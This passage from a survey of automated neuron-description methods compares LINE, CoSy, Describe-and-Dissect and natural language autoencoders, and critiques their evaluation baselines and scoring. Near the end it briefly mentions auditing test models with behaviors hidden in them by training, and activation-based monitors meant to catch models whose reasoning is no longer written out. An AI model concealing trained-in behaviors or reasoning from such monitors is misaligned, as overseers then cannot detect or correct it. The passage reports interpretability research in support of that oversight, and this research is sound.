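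LINE tends instead to choose labels that are too narrow, because it keeps the concept with the highest average activation. Like CoSy's difference in means, this score favors "dalmatian" over "dog" for a neuron that responds to all dogs but slightly more to dalmatians. A broad concept can score higher only if its generated images happen to activate the neuron strongly, or if the right narrow concept is not among the candidates.

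Zaigrajew and colleagues added the summary step to counter this tendency. The step has little effect because the summary has to score higher than the narrower concepts on the same metric. In a longer run with 20 rounds, only about 4% of the final labels came from the summary.

The search can also miss a second meaning. In the example above, pool tables activate the neuron more than dumbbells do, but the label "weightlifting" leaves them out. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the language model focused too narrowly on the highest-scoring idea. When they joined each neuron's top three concepts with "and", the correlation between the label and the activations of a ResNet-18 rose from 0.057 to 0.097. They kept the single label as their main method, partly because the longer ones can be complicated or consist of synonyms. Even so, the longer labels seem better for neurons with several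 meanings.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, look for several meanings per neuron from the start. They crop a neuron's top 20 images to the regions that activate it, cluster the crops, and label each cluster. They then generate images of each label and check how often these activate the neuron. For neuron 162 of a ResNet-18, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, so they rejected the second label. The method could in principle label dog faces and cupcakes separately, provided both are among the top 20 images.

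Generated images of a concept show whether the concept is enough to activate a neuron. To test whether it is also necessary, Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image editor to remove the labeled object from photographs that activate the neuron. Removing a volcano brought one neuron's activation close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. However, the editor sometimes failed to remove the object or changed other things, and a change in image size alone could lower the activation. Someone therefore has to inspect the edited images.

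### Dependence on the inputs

A language model can describe only the behavior that the selected inputs reveal. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already shown with BERT that a neuron can appear to have different meanings in different text collections. OpenAI warns that even a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation in the text that GPT-4 saw. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado and only rarely to tornadoes, so a small sample could easily miss its response to tornadoes.

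Bai and colleagues used satellite images, ImageNet and Broden as probing data to describe the neurons of a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite images into ten types of land cover. Describe-and-Dissect produced fishing-related descriptions for 41.65% of the neurons in layer 4. Removing all of these neurons left the network's overall accuracy unchanged at 95.26%, and no class's accuracy changed by even 0.01 points. The researchers conclude that the fishing neurons are irrelevant to the task.

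A possible explanation is that these neurons never fire. A neuron that is zero on every image has no real exemplars, so the program would describe whichever images its sorting puts first. The first class in ImageNet is the tench, a fish that people often photograph in an angler's hands. If this is what happened, the order of the files determined the descriptions of about 850 neurons. In any case, nothing in the descriptions showed that something was wrong.

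Ji and colleagues try to exclude neurons without a clear function before describing the rest. They divide the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by the median and keep the neuron only if the ratio is high enough. This should remove many neurons that respond about equally to everything, but it also penalizes neurons that respond to common features. If blue appears in more than half of the images, a neuron that responds to blue has a high median activation and therefore a low ratio, even if "blue" describes it perfectly.

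Methods that generate images depend less on the probing dataset and more on the generator. LINE's generator could not draw "weighted axis" properly, and Zaigrajew and colleagues expect trouble with medical and satellite images. The results also depend on the starting list of labels. LINE failed to identify a feature for graduation attire, which they blame partly on starting with unrelated ImageNet labels. A better guess might have activated the feature strongly, but the language model had no useful scores to build on.

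### Words that come from the describing model

MILAN's captioner reproduced its annotators' habits, and CLIP-Dissect could name a heron neuron from pictures that contained no birds. Language models have a far larger vocabulary than either method, but a fluent description can still reflect what the model usually writes more than what the neuron does. For one neuron, Describe-and-Dissect's first candidate description was "Visual Elements", which fits every picture. Its final selection step replaced this with "colorful festive settings".

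When candidate descriptions are tested on generated images, the neuron's responses help determine which description is chosen. In a study of 200 neurons by Bai and colleagues, this selection step raised the average rating slightly, from 3.84 to 3.97 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Open vocabulary also adds little to some of the results. Bai and colleagues replaced BLIP's captions with single words that CLIP chose from a list of 20,000, then compared descriptions of output neurons with the class names. The average similarity fell only from 0.459 to 0.447. Output neurons are easy to name with a word or two, so long captions have little advantage in this test. They found single words much more limiting for hidden neurons, though they based this on examples.

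In LINE, the language model supplies the winning label for only 25% of neurons on average. The remaining labels are ImageNet class names from the starting list. Ji and colleagues still choose all their labels from a fixed concept set.

The describing model's habits can also affect scoring. GPT-4 wrote the explanations of GPT-2's neurons and also predicted activations from them. *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features* uses Llama 3 70B as both explainer and scorer in most of its experiments. If a model interprets a vague phrase the same way when writing and scoring, it can give the phrase a higher score than a human reader would. The same concern applied when one SigLIP model chose descriptions and another judged them. Using people or an unrelated model as scorers would reduce this problem.

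### Scores without a baseline

Bau and colleagues used the rotation test as a baseline for AlexNet's neurons. Many later studies reported scores for language-model explanations without a comparable baseline.

In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Automated scoring rated many of the resulting features as interpretable, much as it did for features from trained transformers. This can happen because text itself has structure. Even a transformer with random weights produces similar activations each time the same word appears, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word.

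The rotation test measures whether neurons are easier to describe than other directions in the same layer, and a comparison with untrained networks shows how much of a score depends on training. A feature of a trained transformer can be meaningful even if an untrained one has a similar feature, but a good score alone can't show that the network learned the concept. Image networks have a milder version of this problem, since La Rosa and colleagues' default formulas also appeared in untrained networks.

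Researchers have started to include more controls. *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features* measures how well the scorer does when given a random explanation, which shows how much of a score is unrelated to the feature. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines for neurons, much as Bau and colleagues did in 2017.

Bai and colleagues used a control in one of their pruning experiments but not in another. In a network for aerial images, they removed neurons they treated as uninterpretable because no other neuron in the layer seemed to share their concepts. After they retrained the final classifier, accuracy was 0.8 to 2.6 points higher, depending on the layer, than when they removed neurons at random. Without this random control, it would have been hard to tell whether the descriptions helped in choosing neurons.

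In the satellite network, the researchers removed the 29.74% of layer-4 neurons described as "pink" or "purple". Accuracy fell from 95.26% to 24.33%, and the network no longer recognized six of the ten classes. They interpret this as a sign that the network relies on colors unrelated to the task. But if the fishing neurons never fire, the pink and purple neurons are half of those that do. Removing any half of the layer's working neurons might do similar damage, and the experiment included no random removal for comparison.

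### Descriptions of the input that miss the effect on the output

The methods of 2017 to 2022 mostly described what makes a neuron fire. GPT-4's explanations did the same, which OpenAI lists as one of their main limitations. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods. The neuron could make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it could help the network count sentences, and "periods" would accurately describe its activations in both cases.

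Huang and colleagues took an explanation such as "years" to mean that the neuron carries information about years to later parts of the network. They then measured how often changing the neuron had the expected effect. For the best-rated explanations, these changes had little or none of the expected effect.

This is weaker evidence against the descriptions than their high error rates are, because redundancy can hide the effect of a correctly described neuron, as in the example of the three lamp neurons. But the result rules out a common reading of such descriptions, that the network depends on this one neuron to process years.

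In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on inputs often miss how a feature affects a language model's output. They proposed adding information about the output, such as which words the feature makes more likely, and found that combining the two worked best.

Separating what a neuron adds from what makes it fire is easier in a language model than in most layers of an image classifier. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron of the kind it studies adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state, multiplied by an activation that depends on the input.

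Shone and Dunlap choose neurons by both criteria. The selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar text, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding the neurons' vectors changes a model's behavior about as well as trained methods do. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into test models. These tests measure usefulness more directly than a correlation score does, and the results suggest that combining the two kinds of information is an effective fix.

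The newer vision pipelines mostly don't test how a neuron affects the network's classification. They change the input, for example by generating images of volcanoes or editing volcanoes out of photographs, and measure the neuron's response. Testing the neuron's effect on classification would require changing the neuron itself, as Bau and colleagues did when they removed tree neurons from an image generator.

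### What improved, and how much LINE adds

Some limits of the early methods became less important. People no longer have to outline a new concept in hundreds of images before a program can use it. Descriptions can mention combinations and settings without a logical formula. In the study by Bai and colleagues, raters picked Describe-and-Dissect's description as the best of four for 51% of the ResNet-50 neurons and CLIP-Dissect's for 23%. Some pipelines now cover every neuron in a language model or millions of features.

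The ability to test a description on new inputs is probably the most valuable change. Mu and Andreas had to edit their pictures of swimming holes and corridors by hand, whereas the newer pipelines can generate test images for every candidate description. For monkey neurons, Lad and colleagues generated images from each description and estimated the neuron's response with the digital twin. For 96.1% of the neurons in area V4, a middle stage of the visual system, the images produced a response above the 95th percentile for natural photographs. Random photographs did so for about 10% of neurons. This is a cleaner test than one that reuses the search images, because the images were generated after the description and the program didn't revise the description in response to the results. It shows that the descriptions name something that strongly drives the neurons, at least in the simulation,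 but like CoSy, it can't detect a description that is too narrow.

LINE's results are harder to interpret because it generates images to find a description, and CoSy, its main benchmark, also generates images to score that description. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of six networks. They also reported the correlation between each neuron's activations on real images and SigLIP's measure of how well those images match the description.

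| Method | CoSy, AUC | CoSy, difference in means | Correlation on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with a different image generator | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| LINE without the language model | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

LINE and CoSy normally use the same image generator. When LINE searched with a different one, its CoSy scores fell slightly but stayed above those of the older methods, so the shared generator explains only a small part of its lead. A larger concern is that LINE searches for the concept whose generated images activate the neuron most, which is nearly what CoSy measures. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose their labels by other criteria. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither CoSy score passes both of the sanity tests by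 Oikarinen and colleagues.

Without the language model, LINE returns the best ImageNet class name from its starting list. This version already reaches an AUC of 0.90, which accounts for more than half of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect. On real images, the ten rounds of proposals raise the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047, and in three of the six networks the class names alone do better. The language model seems to find concepts that activate the neurons more strongly, but there is little sign that these concepts describe the neurons' overall behavior better.

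The choice of vocabulary also affects the comparison. CoSy's original evaluation added class names to the vocabularies of the older methods, and Zaigrajew and colleagues removed them. For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP-Dissect had an AUC of 0.95 in the original evaluation and 0.87 in theirs, and INVERT had 0.96 and 0.88. LINE, which starts from class names, scores 0.97 for this network. The two evaluations used different samples of neurons, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of LINE's lead on this network may disappear if the older methods' vocabularies also include class names. A bug also put Describe-and-Dissect at a disadvantage on the two transformers.

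LINE still has the highest average correlation, and that result doesn't depend on generated images. But its lead over Describe-and-Dissect is small, and all of the correlations are very low. Even a correlation of 0.047 corresponds to only about 0.2% of the variance in a neuron's activations. The correlations are well below those in the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, so they are more useful for ranking the methods than for judging how good a typical description is.

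The method of Ji and colleagues has a similar problem. Its labels have an average activation rate of 86% on generated images, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 51% for Describe-and-Dissect. But the method uses this same rate to reject labels, which partly explains the high average. On output neurons, where the correct answer is known, its labels are about as close to the class names (similarity 0.455) as CLIP-Dissect's are with the same word list (0.446).

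### Trained describers return

MILAN trained a small captioner on human-written descriptions. Researchers later returned to the idea of training a model to write descriptions, this time with large language models. In 2024, the research lab Transluce fine-tuned an open-weight model to describe neurons. Other projects train a model to take activations directly as input, without exemplars, and to describe the network's whole internal state at one point in a text instead of a single neuron.

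*LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. Training requires examples of activations paired with correct descriptions, and *LatentQA* identifies collecting these pairs as a key difficulty. It generates its question-and-answer pairs automatically, whereas Hernandez and colleagues paid annotators. Automatic generation works only when researchers can tell what the activations should contain, for example because they know the text that produced them.

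Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for correct descriptions in the main part of training. They use two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns an activation vector h into a text z, and the other, shortened to its earlier layers, turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between h and ĥ, so the text has to contain enough information to recover the activations. The measure of success is the share of variance explained,

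1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean of h‖²).

A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean vector, and 1 is perfect. The models reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages that produced the activations. This alone brings the share of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. A penalty during the rest of the training helps keep the text readable. The descriptions keep the summaries' style, with short paragraphs and bold headings, much as MILAN's captions keep the style of its annotators.

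The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that these false details usually fit the text's theme, and that claims repeated at neighboring tokens are more likely to be true. Such errors can occur even when the share of variance explained is high, because a wrong king from the right dynasty may still help to reconstruct the vector.

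Researchers can edit these texts to test their effect on the model's output, which isn't possible with most neuron descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme, the description suggested that it would end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, sometimes with awkward results. In another case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the model answered an English question in Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

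In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic now puts more effort into tools that inspect activations. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, reading their output becomes a less dependable way to notice misbehavior. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
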